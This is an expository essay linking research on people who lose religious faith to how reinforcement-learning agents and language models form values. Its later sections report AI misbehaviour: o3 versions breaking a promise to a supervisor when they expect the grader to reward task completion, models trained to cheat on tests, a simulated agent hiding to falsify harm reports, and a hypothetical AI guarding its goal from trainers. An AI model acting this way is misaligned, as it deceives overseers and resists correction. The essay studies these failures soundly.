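The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 28 per cent of American adults no longer identified with the religion of their childhood. The figure was 36 per cent in the Netherlands and 50 per cent in South Korea, but about 5 per cent or less in India and Nigeria. Not all of these people stopped believing in God. Some changed churches, and Pew found in 2024 that about seven in ten Americans with no religious affiliation believed in God or some other higher power.

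Researchers call the loss or abandonment of a faith deconversion. In 2009 Heinz Streib and colleagues published a study of it in Germany and the United States, based on interviews with about a hundred people who had left religious groups. Some people moved to a stricter group or to another religion, some kept their beliefs but stopped belonging to a group, and some put together a spirituality of their own. Others gave up religion altogether, which Streib calls a secularising exit.

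Among people who leave a religion, only those who take the secularising exit have clearly removed God from their world models. Many of the others have revised their idea of him, much as the agent revised its corridor. A man who once believed in a watchful father in heaven may now believe in a love that runs through everything, and he can translate his old duties to fit the new belief. A survey that counts everyone who has left a religion will group such people with Ingrid.

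Streib's comparison also suggests that leaving a religious group is harder in some countries than in others. American deconverts tended to report more personal growth than people who had stayed, while German deconverts were more likely to show signs of a crisis.

*Ontological crisis*, an encyclopedia entry on the alignment forum LessWrong, uses the loss of faith in God as its clear human example. In its account, believers' goals suddenly become obsolete, perhaps even nonsensical, and they have to rebuild their preferences. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* supports part of this description. The young people interviewed described turmoil at first, often because they feared God's punishment, then mourning for their lost beliefs, and then gradual adaptation. The entry is less convincing about how much a former believer has to rebuild.

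### What former believers keep

*Religious residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2021) compared people who were religious, formerly religious and never religious. Its three studies drew on nationally representative samples from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong, and the first included about 3,000 people. Former believers differed from both other groups in how they thought, felt and behaved. The John Templeton Foundation's *Here's how religion imprints us even when we walk away* reports that they held a "psychological middle ground", with moral attitudes and helpful behaviour closer to those of believers than of people who had never been religious.

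Former believers can average between believers and the never religious even if none of them falls in between. Suppose believers score 5 on some measure and the never religious score 3. If half of the former believers still think and live as believers do and the other half are indistinguishable from the never religious, the group will average 4. The researchers sorted people by whether they identified as religious, so some of their former believers probably still believed in God. Part of the residue may then be belief that never went away, which would be little evidence about whether values can outlast belief.

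The care that outlasts belief is hard to explain with the simplest account of learning. Suppose Ingrid got a reward of 1 on each of 20 Thursdays at the hall, and had both "people are fed" and "God is pleased" in mind every time. Under the rule from the section on friendship, the two share every update, and each ends with a value of about 0.49. For a colleague who got the same rewards but never believed, all of the value would go to "people are fed", which would end at 0.88. So when Ingrid drops God from her world model, she should care less about the hungry than her colleague does. The surveys found the opposite, with former believers caring more than people who had never believed.

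The rule can account for this if religion made the rewards larger. In the example, Ingrid would need about 1.8 times her colleague's reward each Thursday to care as much as her colleague after losing her faith. Praise from the congregation and the warmth of a service might well make up the difference. She may also have found new reasons to cook after losing the old one, a possibility the rule leaves out.

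The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values*, an article by researchers who worked with Van Tongeren and DeWall, says that besides belief, religion gives people a way of thinking about the world, habits such as prayer and attendance, and a network of friends. Each of these could last for a while after someone stops believing in God. Van Tongeren, DeWall and two colleagues have reported that the residue of religion in people's moral judgements fades over time. Extinction would cause this once the praise stopped, but ten years among unbelieving friends would also cause it.

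Religion's lingering effects on people who leave it extend well beyond morality. In *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously*, DeWall and Van Tongeren ran three studies with 2,214 people and found that those who had left religion had a stronger preference for religious products than those who had never been religious. In the paper's full title, they attribute this to ritual and community. A woman who buys a nativity set every December after losing her faith may like how it looks, or it may remind her of her mother. We wouldn't take the purchase as evidence that she still cares what God thinks.

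### Who leaves

All the differences so far could have existed before anyone left their religion. If the people who left had always been less devout than those who stayed, they would fall between believers and the never religious even if losing their faith had changed nothing about them. Researchers can rule this out only by questioning the same people before and after they leave.

The New Zealand part of the research on religious residue follows people over time. Young, reporting on it for the British Psychological Society, writes that volunteers who lost their religion were more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. Van Tongeren takes this as evidence that helpfulness persists after religious identity has gone. Young points out that many people who were never religious also volunteer, so volunteering may be a stable part of who someone is, whatever they believe.

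The comparison also needs a baseline from people who stayed religious. Suppose 40 volunteers lose their religion and 30 of them keep volunteering, which sounds like residue. If 38 of 40 volunteers who stayed religious kept it up over the same years, losing religion went together with a clear drop in volunteering. If only 30 did, the two groups did not differ.

*Faith after an Earthquake* shows how a study could include such a baseline. It sorted New Zealanders by whether they were religious in 2009 and again in 2011, after the Christchurch earthquakes. This produced four groups: people who had lost their faith, people who had found one, people who had stayed religious, and people who had stayed nonreligious. The study then compared changes in how healthy each group felt, but few studies have applied the same design to values.

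A change in values that appears only after people leave religion may still have another cause. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* linked the loss of belief to automation, using the same national survey from 2009 to 2020, which asked people whether they believed in a God, yes or no. If a new job working with machines can weaken someone's faith, it may also directly change what they want from life, and a researcher who looked only at faith and values would wrongly attribute that change to the loss of faith.

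People who leave religion may also differ from those who stay in how quickly they unlearn things. *Cognitive flexibility and religious disbelief* gave religious and nonreligious people a card-sorting test in which a rule that has been earning points stops working without warning. Nonreligious people gave up the old rule more readily. If quick unlearners are more likely to leave religion, former believers should lose their religious habits faster than those who stayed would if they left, and the surveys might understate how much of those habits an average believer would keep after losing belief. But the study compared people at only one point in time, so living without religion may instead have made them more flexible.

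Culture is another possible explanation, and it would fit Millidge's view. Most former believers had religious parents, and often religious schools and neighbours, who taught them to be honest and to visit the sick. They may have learned these things as rules of their community and never connected them closely with God. Residue has been found in Hong Kong and the Netherlands as well as the United States, which makes it less likely that one country's Christian culture is responsible. But these findings don't separate the effect of believing in God from that of growing up among believers. That would require studying people who had one without the other.

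### Prayer, soup and Sundays

Suppose Ingrid stops praying within a month of losing her belief in God. Her prayers then depended on her belief, much as a rat that wants only sugar would stop pressing a lever that no longer delivered it. This doesn't mean that she cared less about God than she thought. A parent who learned that a daughter had never existed would also stop telephoning, and nobody would conclude that the parent had wanted only the calls. Care can be sincere even if it ends when someone stops believing that its object exists, and that ending may be good evidence that the care was for the object and not for a comforting feeling. If Ingrid had wanted only the calm, she could have kept praying as a relaxation exercise, as some former believers do.

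If she goes on cooking soup, that shows only that she didn't need the belief to do so. Her care for the people in the hall may have been independent of God from the start, although she had no occasion to notice it while both gave her reason to cook. She may instead have moved her care to a principle, such as that nobody in a rich country should go hungry, or she may go for the company of the other cooks. Her response when the cooks fall out with one another, or when the council opens a better kitchen across the street, can help show which it is.

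Her Sundays are harder to interpret. If she still doesn't shop but can't say why, and would happily go once a friend pointed out that the shops were open, she has a habit that outlived its purpose. Long training makes a rat's lever pressing continue after the reward is devalued, and she has had forty years of practice. But a new unbeliever may also be like Balleine's full rats, and need to spend a few Sundays at the supermarket before the change in her beliefs affects her behaviour. If she has done so and still prefers to keep the day free, she has come to value rest for its own sake.

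Fear can remain as well. One of the Polish interviewees recalled that "the idea that leaving the church meant I would go to hell" had been terrifying. *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) studied such negative beliefs in people who had left religion, and its subtitle calls them "lingering". A fear of hell might be a conditioned response that persists whatever the person now thinks, like a fear of the dark, but it might also be consistent with her beliefs. If her belief in hell has fallen from certainty to one per cent, and she thinks hell is a thousand times worse than anything else she fears, she still has ten times as much to dread from it as from a certainty of the next worst thing. She would call herself an unbeliever in a survey, yet she could fear hell without valuing anything missing from her model of the world.

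## Trained artificial agents

Researchers can repeat an artificial agent's training with one detail changed, whereas nobody can repeat Ingrid's childhood so that she still cooks soup every Thursday but never hears of God. Researchers also write the agent's reward function and choose what it observes, so they know what triggered the reward, which is usually the hardest thing to establish about a person. They still have to find out whether the agent learned to pursue the hidden thing they had in mind or a cue that happened to go with it.

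### Seeing that a partner is hungry

Capuchin monkeys sometimes share food through the mesh between their cages. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built a simple simulation of this with two agents. One, the possessor, has food. At every step it either eats or passes food to its partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is high or low. At each step, high energy has a one in ten chance of turning low, and only food restores it.

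The possessor receives reward when its drive falls. Drive measures how far the possessor's body is from the state it should be in, and is about 0.05 when energy is high and about 3 when it is low. Yoshida and Man trained possessors under four conditions. In the first, the possessor had only its own drive. In the second, it could also observe the partner's energy. In the third, the researchers coupled the two bodies by adding half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own, much as Zhang and Hackel tied a cartoon character's moods to a participant's money. The fourth combined this coupling with the ability to observe the partner's energy.

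Without the coupling, the possessor has no reason to pass food, even when it sees that its partner is starving. Passing brings it no reward and carries a one in ten risk of becoming hungry. The penalty for becoming hungry is about 2.9, so the expected penalty for passing is about 0.3. With the coupling, feeding a hungry partner lowers the combined drive by about 1.5, which easily outweighs the expected penalty.

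After training, possessors that could only observe the partner rarely passed food, while coupled possessors kept both agents alive. Coupled possessors that couldn't see the partner's energy passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it. Those that could see the partner's energy were more likely to pass food when it was low.

Yoshida and Man got the same result in a corridor, where the possessor had to carry food from one end to the partner at the other, and in an open field, where both agents could move and gather food. In the field either agent might need help, because an agent whose energy falls too low can't move until the other feeds it. Even so, agents without the coupling didn't learn to help.

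Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that care could arise without anyone adding it. An agent that can be damaged and die, and that tries to keep its options open over a long time, will often depend on others who can act. It would then have a reason to protect them, and might come to treat them as part of itself. The open field is only weak evidence against this, because accidents there disable each agent about once in 2,000 steps, and the agents discount the future so heavily that a reward 300 steps away counts for about 5 per cent of an immediate one. Agents that looked further ahead might learn to help, although they might value the partner only as a means.

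Predicting a partner's behaviour doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026), agents played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agents predicted each other's moves, and a number λ between 0 and 1 set how much weight they gave to the partner's points rather than their own. When λ was 0, better prediction didn't lead to cooperation.

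In a single round, if the partner cooperates with probability q, the agent gives up an average of 1 + q points by cooperating and the partner gains 4 − q. The agent should therefore cooperate when λ is greater than (1 + q)/5, which is 0.4 if the partner is certain to cooperate and 0.2 if it is certain to defect. An agent with λ above 0.4 cooperates whatever the partner does, so a ruthless partner can defect every round, getting 5 points each time while the agent gets none. Albarracin and colleagues found this kind of exploitation in their longer games when one agent cared much more than the other.

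Their agents don't learn by reinforcement, and the researchers set λ by hand, just as Yoshida and Man set the strength of the coupling. In both cases the agent's objective included concern for the partner from the start. Yoshida and Man's agents learned from reward only how to act on that concern. This is closer to Byrnes's inborn circuit than to shard theory, in which the concern is learned.

### Judging others by oneself

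In the simulations described so far, the possessor had direct access to its partner's energy. Animals have to judge from a face or a posture, so Yoshida and Man also tried a version in which the partner's energy was a latent variable. The same fixed network turned each agent's energy into an outward expression, a list of five numbers. The possessor learned a decoder that inferred its own energy from its own expression, then applied it to the partner's expression.

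The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in the corridor, with a trained decoder and with one that Yoshida and Man left in its random initial state.

| What the possessor had | Trained decoder | Random decoder |
|---|---|---|
| No coupling, saw the partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| No coupling, saw the decoded energy | 342 | 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupling, and saw the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
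| Coupling, and saw the decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A partner that starts at its ideal energy and never eats would last 333 steps, so the agents without coupling gave little or no help. Coupled agents survived much longer. Training the decoder clearly helped the coupled agents that also saw the partner's expression or decoded energy.

Possessors with the random decoder were rewarded for lowering the output of a network that hadn't been trained to represent hunger, yet their partners lived three to five times as long as those of uncoupled possessors. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and leave the explanation open. A random network still gives different outputs for different expressions, so feeding the partner may have lowered the output by chance. An agent's helpfulness is therefore poor evidence that its reward tracks the other's need. Even with the trained decoder, the reward depends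 on the partner's expression, so a partner that could look hungry at will would presumably get far more food than it needed.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, apply a similar idea to reward. Other researchers had made agents cooperate by letting each one read the others' rewards, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. In their method, each agent learns from its own experience to predict the reward an event brings. It then applies this prediction to what it sees happening to the others, to estimate what it would have received in their place.

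This resembles Millidge's explanation of empathy, to which Byrnes objected that learning would soon remove the spillover from one's own reward to other people's. Mohamed and colleagues' agents avoid this problem because each trains its predictor only on its own experience, which never includes the data that would correct the spillover. The simulation also centres each agent's observations on that agent, so another agent's apple looks like its own.

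They tested the method in three games. In Escape Room with five agents, at least three must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 point each, to open a door that gives 10 points to each agent standing there. The highest possible total is 17. Agents that learned only from their own reward never pulled the lever, while the best agents using the new method reached 17. Some versions had trouble getting started, because an agent that has never received the door's reward can't recognise when another agent gains it. Mohamed and colleagues solved this by also letting agents estimate how promising another agent's position was.

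In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. The most productive group, whose agents could read one another's true rewards, collected 1,530 apples. Its two poorest members did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. In a group of five inequality-averse agents that estimated one another's rewards, each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. That group's total was only about 12 per cent lower. In the third game, where agents must avoid stripping apple patches bare, those that could read true rewards collected more.

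The estimate is accurate only if everyone values the same things, so the researchers also ran Clean Up with two agents that valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. The other agents estimated these two agents' rewards using their own valuation of apples. Estimating rewards still produced a more even division than reading the true ones, but no group gave more apples to the agents that valued them more. The agents learned to estimate how others were doing, but here too the researchers wrote the concern for others into the objective, so reinforcement didn't teach it.

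### A learner that ignores harm

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, has proposed giving machines something like maternal instincts. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reverses the roles and treats the machine as a child that must first learn care from a mother network. It begins with a theorem that helps explain why the possessors that only watched their partners didn't help them.

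Suppose two worlds differ only in a list of which events harm somebody. The same actions lead to the same events and bring the learner the same rewards in both worlds, but giving a thirsty person a certain drink counts as harm in one and as relief in the other. According to the theorem, a learner that only maximises its own reward, and whose inputs don't include the list, will go through exactly the same training in both worlds and end up behaving the same way.

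The learner maximises its expected total reward, which depends on how the world works, where the learner starts, what it gets rewards for and its current parameters. None of these includes the list of harms, so if two worlds differ only in that list, the first training step is the same in both. The learner then has the same parameters in both worlds, so the second step is also the same, and so on. When Balogh reversed every harm label in a simulated world, the learner's training stayed identical to the last bit.

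Care therefore requires what Balogh calls a witness, a source of learning whose signal depends on what happens to the other person. The theorem is close to true by definition, and it assumes that events unfold the same way in both worlds. In practice, harming people usually changes what happens next. A shopkeeper who poisons a customer loses that customer's business, so even one who learns only from the day's takings has some kind of witness. Balogh also points out that the theorem doesn't rule out care arising from richer training, and doesn't show that what a language model knows about care has no effect.

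In Balogh's simulated world, people become thirsty, and the child has two steps to bring them water or can work on its own task instead. Serving someone earns thanks worth 3, which is only a weak reward for helping. Once the child's own task is worth more than 3, the child does better by ignoring the thirsty person. A penalty for harm only raises this threshold. With a penalty of 10, the child ignores people when its own task is worth more than 13, and with a penalty of 1,000, when it is worth more than 1,003.

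Balogh's solution is a veto, in which the child learns a separate measure of how acceptable each action is for the people it affects and chooses only among actions that pass a threshold, however much reward the others would bring. If no action passes, it must take the least harmful one. In the main test, a child without this measure neglected people at a rate of 0.354 per step (weighted toward earlier steps), although it could observe that they were thirsty. Some harm is unavoidable in this world, at a rate of 0.0118. Children with the measure and the veto reached that minimum in four of five runs, but the fifth had avoidable harm at a rate of 0.199. The test as a whole didn't meet the criteria Balogh had set in advance, partly because one of them required less harm than the unavoidable minimum.

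In another trial, the child could also hide, which earned a high reward but falsified what the witness observed. One child's measure learned from reports of harm. That child hid at almost every step, and its real harm rose to 0.264 per step, about 22 times the unavoidable level, while its reported harm was zero. A second child's measure learned from changes in people's actual state. That child didn't hide when hiding would have hurt somebody, and its harm stayed at the unavoidable level.

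The first child is a small version of Yudkowsky's machine whose goal is a certain webcam reading. The second avoids that failure because Balogh's world gives it the person's state, and Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to do that for a real system. The paper's strongest guarantees also assume that designers have listed the harms, described every relevant kind of situation (27 in this world) and given the child a correct model of each action's results. Balogh leaves open how a language model would recognise such situations. The paper is a single-author preprint about small, hand-built worlds, so it is better evidence about what care requires than about whether anyone can build care into a large system.

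### The coin at the end of the level

Even if reward depends on the right thing, an agent may learn to pursue something else. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and is rewarded for reaching a coin at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin. The agent still got through the level well, but it generally ran to the end and ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

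The reward function was correct, since it rewarded the agent only for the coin. But the coin and the end of the level had always appeared together, so the learning rule should have given them equal credit. The agent instead favoured the end of the level much more strongly, perhaps because running right is easier for a network to learn than looking for a coin.

Still, the coin did seem to acquire a little value. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper's own method, ACE, raised this to 65.42 per cent. The paper calls this more than a twofold improvement, which is true of the margin over the baseline (9.9 points against 3.6) but not of the success rate.

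Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became rarer as they varied the coin's position more during training. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. This agrees with the learning rule, because the agent got a reward for reaching the coin, even when it was short of the end, and none for reaching the end without it.

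In practice, situations in which the two goals differ may be rare. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes, and the cheese is in the corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000. A mouse that always runs to the corner gets 99.9 per cent of the possible reward, so ordinary training, which maximises average reward, does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that such training can produce the wrong goal if these situations are rare enough. It proposes minimising the agent's worst regret across situations, where regret is the difference between what the agent earns in a situation and the most it could have earned there. The corner-running mouse does as badly as possible in the thousandth maze, so this objective rules it out. The paper proves that the method is robust to this failure, but designers still need a reward that is correct in the thousandth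 maze.

### Language models and their graders

Language models start reinforcement learning with a much richer world model than a game-playing agent does, because they have already learned to predict enormous amounts of text. A grader (a person, a program or another model) then scores their output, and the score provides the reward. The language model could learn to pursue what its developers intended, the grader's approval, or some cue that tended to accompany high scores.

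*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs with two small language models. The models learned to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. In some runs the grader was an answer key, so reward closely followed the truth. In others, another language model judged the answers without the key.

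Even with the answer key, the models didn't learn to recognise the truth on new questions. They were no better at choosing which questions to answer than the untrained model could be by answering each question 32 times and giving up where its answers disagreed most. A model can't check whether its answer to a new question is true, but it can use its own confidence, and the reward for truth seems to have trained the models to do that. Yue and Vance also rewarded models for giving the answer that most of their own untrained attempts had agreed on, without a key or a judge. On new questions, these models did about as well as those trained with the key, with an average difference of 0.2 points out of 100.

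The models did learn to refuse kinds of question on which a judge had rejected correct answers. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model said "I don't know" when asked for 98 per cent of the former-state capitals it had known, though it still named the capital of Kazakhstan. The researchers also copied a judge's verdicts at a more lenient setting and changed only those on the 12 answers. Training on the altered copy raised refusals from 5 to 90 per cent.

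These models also refused most of the former-state capitals that their own judge would have accepted, so they weren't predicting the judge's verdicts. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly named 94 per cent of the capitals it had refused, so it could still produce most of the answers. The model already represented former states as a category, and in training that feature separated rejected answers from accepted ones, so the low reward became associated with it. The overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem.

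A more capable model may also represent the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to pursue the grader's approval. This is hard to observe directly because, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that seeks good grades behaves just like one that does what its developers intend. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

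The researchers made two copies of each version and trained both further on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents implied that the grader rewards task completion, and 9 per cent when they implied that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

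This works like a devaluation test. If the late version had valued keeping its promise for its own sake, it should have kept it whatever the grader rewarded. For the most part, it kept its promise only when it expected the grader to reward honesty, so honesty seems to have been largely a means to reward. The documents may have had other effects, since both sets made the early version break its promise less often. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more prominent to the model.

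Other results support the same conclusion. Across 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers as training went on, while its preferences between the other parties changed much less. Højmark and colleagues also applied the test to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and to versions of it trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. They cite Anthropic reports that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 also speculated about what a grader would check.

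This might happen because of how the learning rule assigns credit. Over thousands of tasks, the intended goal keeps changing, but whenever reward comes, the grader has approved. Like "is happy" in the cartoon scenes, the grader's approval should get most of the credit, provided the model can represent it. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow for a similar reason, because working out what the grader will approve helps in many different training environments.

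This also makes the problem harder to fix than the one with the coin. Moving the coin worked because the reward moved with it, but a language model's reward always depends on the grader's judgement. If developers add tasks in which that judgement differs from what they intended, the model is rewarded for following the grader. If they correct the grader so that the two agree, a model that follows the intention and one that follows the grader get the same reward. Varied experience favours caring about a friend's happiness over any one sign of it, but here it would favour seeking the grader's approval.

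Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further changes to itself. Both would follow the grader as long as they thought there was one. If they concluded that nobody was grading them, the first would have nothing left to aim for, and the second would be free to pursue its other goal.

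## Whether the human evidence carries over to machines

A parent and a language model can both have long histories of reward. The parent ends up caring about a daughter's health, while a late version of o3 mostly kept its promises when it expected its grader to reward honesty. Turner and Pope think researchers could work out how care forms in people and use the answer to train machines. Their inference has four steps:

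1. People care about things that they can only infer.
2. They come to care within one lifetime, by learning from reward.
3. This learning doesn't depend on anything that machines lack.
4. So training with reward could make a machine care about things that it can only infer.

The conclusion is only that training could produce a caring machine. This would be true even if one training run in a thousand did so and nobody could tell which. Turner and Pope hope that a better understanding of people would turn this possibility into a method, but the four steps don't show that it would.

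The claim that people care about inferred things has the best support. About seven in ten participants in Arrieta Zefferino's experiment gave some weight to a fact that Alex would never discover. But the claim is easy to satisfy, since it is true even of a shopper who never thinks about pigs but would be upset to see one in distress. We would not want a powerful machine to care about people only in that way.

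### What the genome can point at

Turner defended the claim about learning in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose engineers want an AI that values trees. They can't write a program before training to count the trees in the AI's learned world model, because they don't know which parts of the network will represent trees, or how. Turner thinks the genome faces the same obstacle. It could specify a detector for cute faces, because signals from the eye arrive along nerves in predictable positions, but not one for thoughts about death, because where each brain stores that idea depends on learning.

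Turner argues that care can't be explained by a circuit that detects the idea of a person from its rough position relative to simpler ideas, such as edges and shapes. Brain areas develop very differently in people born blind, so the circuit would miss the idea in them, yet they care about others too. He put the chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about people below 4 per cent. He later put the chance of access to several kinds of mental event at about 3 per cent, partly because of old research showing that chicks' pecking, which Konrad Lorenz had treated as innate, develops from movements they make inside the egg.

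Turner concludes that one of three things must be true. The first is that evolution produced a mechanism for pointing at learned concepts, and engineers could copy it. The second is that it produced one they couldn't copy. The third is that evolution never pointed at learned concepts, and people's values grew out of much simpler innate machinery. Turner favours the third, which would be encouraging for engineers, since they can build simple machinery too.

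Some readers replied that evolution didn't need a way to find concepts in the finished brain. Animals regulated hunger and fled danger long before they had a cortex. When the cortex evolved, one argued, it received signals from these older control systems and learned to predict them. A man's heart speeds up when he imagines a stranger with a knife, so the idea is linked to the body's alarm response even though no gene specifies where the idea is in his brain. Turner later agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but he doubted that anyone had shown the genome reaching abstract concepts this way. He also didn't see how bodily signals would make love for one's family easier to specify.

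Another reader pointed to imprinting. A newly hatched chick has a crude innate circuit that responds to any large thing that moves and stays nearby, which is nearly always its mother. That signal trains a learned circuit, which soon recognises the mother in particular. The reader calls this proxy matching. It fails when the proxy picks out the wrong thing, so a chick that hatches beside a person or a glider may follow that instead. The reader thinks empathy starts in the same way, from faces and voices that reliably reveal emotion. Turner answered that a chick can see a large moving object, so imprinting is a case of the genome using the senses, which he had always accepted was possible. He couldn't think of a proxy that would reliably pick out "someone is cheating me".

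Everyone in this debate thinks that people learn the concepts they have as adults, and that innate machinery makes some of those concepts important to them. They disagree about how elaborate the machinery is. Byrnes guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Engineers could write the shorter description if they knew what to put in it.

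### What twin studies can settle

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected to the same claim on different grounds. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he argued that shard theory comes close to treating the newborn mind as a blank slate, which research on twins and adopted children contradicts. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Miller cited a review of about 18,000 traits, measured in more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 49 per cent. Political values are about 40 per cent heritable, and religious and moral values are heritable too. The heritability of intelligence rises from roughly 20 per cent in infancy to 80 per cent in adulthood, whereas Miller thought shard theory implied that it should fall as experience accumulates.

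These figures are less damaging than they look, because heritability measures differences between people, not the origins of a trait. Nearly everybody has ten fingers because of their genes, but most people with fewer have had an accident, so finger number has low heritability. If evolution had given every parent an equally strong drive to love their children, the heritability of that drive would be zero. A trait can also be highly heritable and still be learned. For example, tall children tend to enjoy basketball more, so genes for height will show up as genes for liking basketball.

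Byrnes explained the rise in genetic influence with age in a similar way. Suppose Alice inherited a reward function that would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but had a sheltered childhood and never heard any. As an adult she meets more people, reads more and finds the ideas that suit her. Her genes then influence her politics more at 40 than at 10, although she learned all her opinions. Pope guessed that genes explain roughly half the variation in a typical trait, including values, and said that shard theory is about how they do so.

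Miller doubted that the mechanism mattered much. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that watch for predators behind them, and many prey animals have pupils suited to scanning the horizon, so he argued that in a sense their bodies encode a fear of death without any neuron that represents it. He added that nobody understands in detail how genes build a finger either, so our ignorance of how they could build a fear doesn't show that they can't. Turner replied that evolution certainly shaped people to avoid dying. He denied only that the genome specifies a circuit that fires when, and only when, someone thinks about death.

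One participant compared the storage capacity of the adult cortex and cerebellum, about 10¹⁵ bits, with that of the genome, about 10⁹. The brain could hold a million times more, so most of its detail must come from experience. This is a good argument about knowledge, but a reward function takes up little space, so a small part of the genome could determine what a person comes to love. The claim that people learn to care from reward therefore still holds, provided "reward" includes whatever evolution built into the circuits that produce it. The claim that machines lack nothing essential is harder to defend, because a machine has none of those circuits unless somebody builds them.

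### Training a machine to value diamonds

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner tries to tell a plausible story of how ordinary training might give an AI the goal its trainers chose. The AI comes to value real diamonds while it is still stupid and keeps valuing them as it becomes intelligent. He uses diamonds instead of human values because they are simpler. The AI eventually kills everyone, which Turner accepts because he is asking only whether it ends up with the chosen goal. He warns that he made up the details and that he thought a route through language models was more likely than the robot in his story.

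| Stage | What the trainers do | What Turner expects the AI to acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Train a large network to predict images, text and other data, with extra material on diamonds | A concept of "diamond" much like a person's |
| Imitation | Have it copy people acting in simulations, some of whom walk to diamonds because they want them | The ability to move a robot body |
| Reward | Reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects | A simple tendency to go to any diamond nearby |
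| Gambles | Penalise it for taking two certain diamonds and reward it for taking an even chance of five | A preference for more diamonds |
| Harder tasks | Put a diamond at the end of mazes and chess games | Planning, along with some liking for power and for games |
| Reflection | Keep training as it learns how its own training works | A motive to protect its liking for diamonds |

The gamble in the fourth row is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so an AI that wants as many as possible should take it.

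The reward stage has to make the AI value diamonds and not gems or shiny things. The learning rule from the section on friendship shows how that might work. Suppose the trainers only ever show the AI diamonds, each with a reward of 1. A diamond is also a gem, shiny, small and an object, so the five features share the credit and end at 0.2 each. A sapphire has four of these features, so its value is 0.8. Suppose the trainers also show the AI a sapphire, some chairs, a large shiny vase and a pebble, with a penalty of 1 for approaching any of them. After enough trials, the rule settles on the only values that predict every result, which are 2 for "diamond", −1 for "object" and 0 for everything else. Turner proposes contrasts of this kind, and suggests that the trainers could also look inside the network and adjust the scenes until only the diamond feature separates the good approaches from the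 bad ones.

He thinks this must happen early, before the AI knows it is in training, because an AI that knew could approach diamonds just to keep its trainers from changing what it really wanted. Afterwards, every maze and every chess game ends with a diamond, so all of them strengthen the liking for diamonds, while only the mazes strengthen a liking for mazes.

### Mistakes in the labels

A commenter who thought most of the plan was basically right saw a "fatal flaw" in it. The trainers decide what counts as a diamond, and they will sometimes be wrong. If the AI has any internal representation of how they decide, that representation will predict reward better than the concept of a diamond does, because it will still predict reward when the trainers make mistakes. Training will then strengthen that representation more than the concept of a diamond, and the AI will end up pursuing whatever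 its trainers would label a diamond.

Pope answered that learners rarely discover the hidden process behind their observations. People don't work out from their pleasures that they have reward circuitry, and have to read about it. Turner added that the AI has learned the concept of a diamond from its earlier training but has never seen anyone hand out labels, so early reward should attach to the concept it already has. The commenter partly accepted this but thought the problem remained, because the AI doesn't need to understand its trainers if their mistakes follow some simple pattern. A robot trained on human ratings had once learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball so that it seemed to the people watching to be grasping it.

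Each side is right about the learning rule for a different kind of mistake. Suppose the AI also has the feature "looks like a cut diamond", and the trainers sometimes show it cut glass.

| How the trainers treat the glass | Value of "diamond" | Value of "looks like a cut diamond" |
|---|---|---|
| Always recognise it | 2 | 0 |
| Mistake it for a diamond one time in twenty, at random | 1.9 | 0.1 |
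| Always mistake it for a diamond | 0 | 2 |

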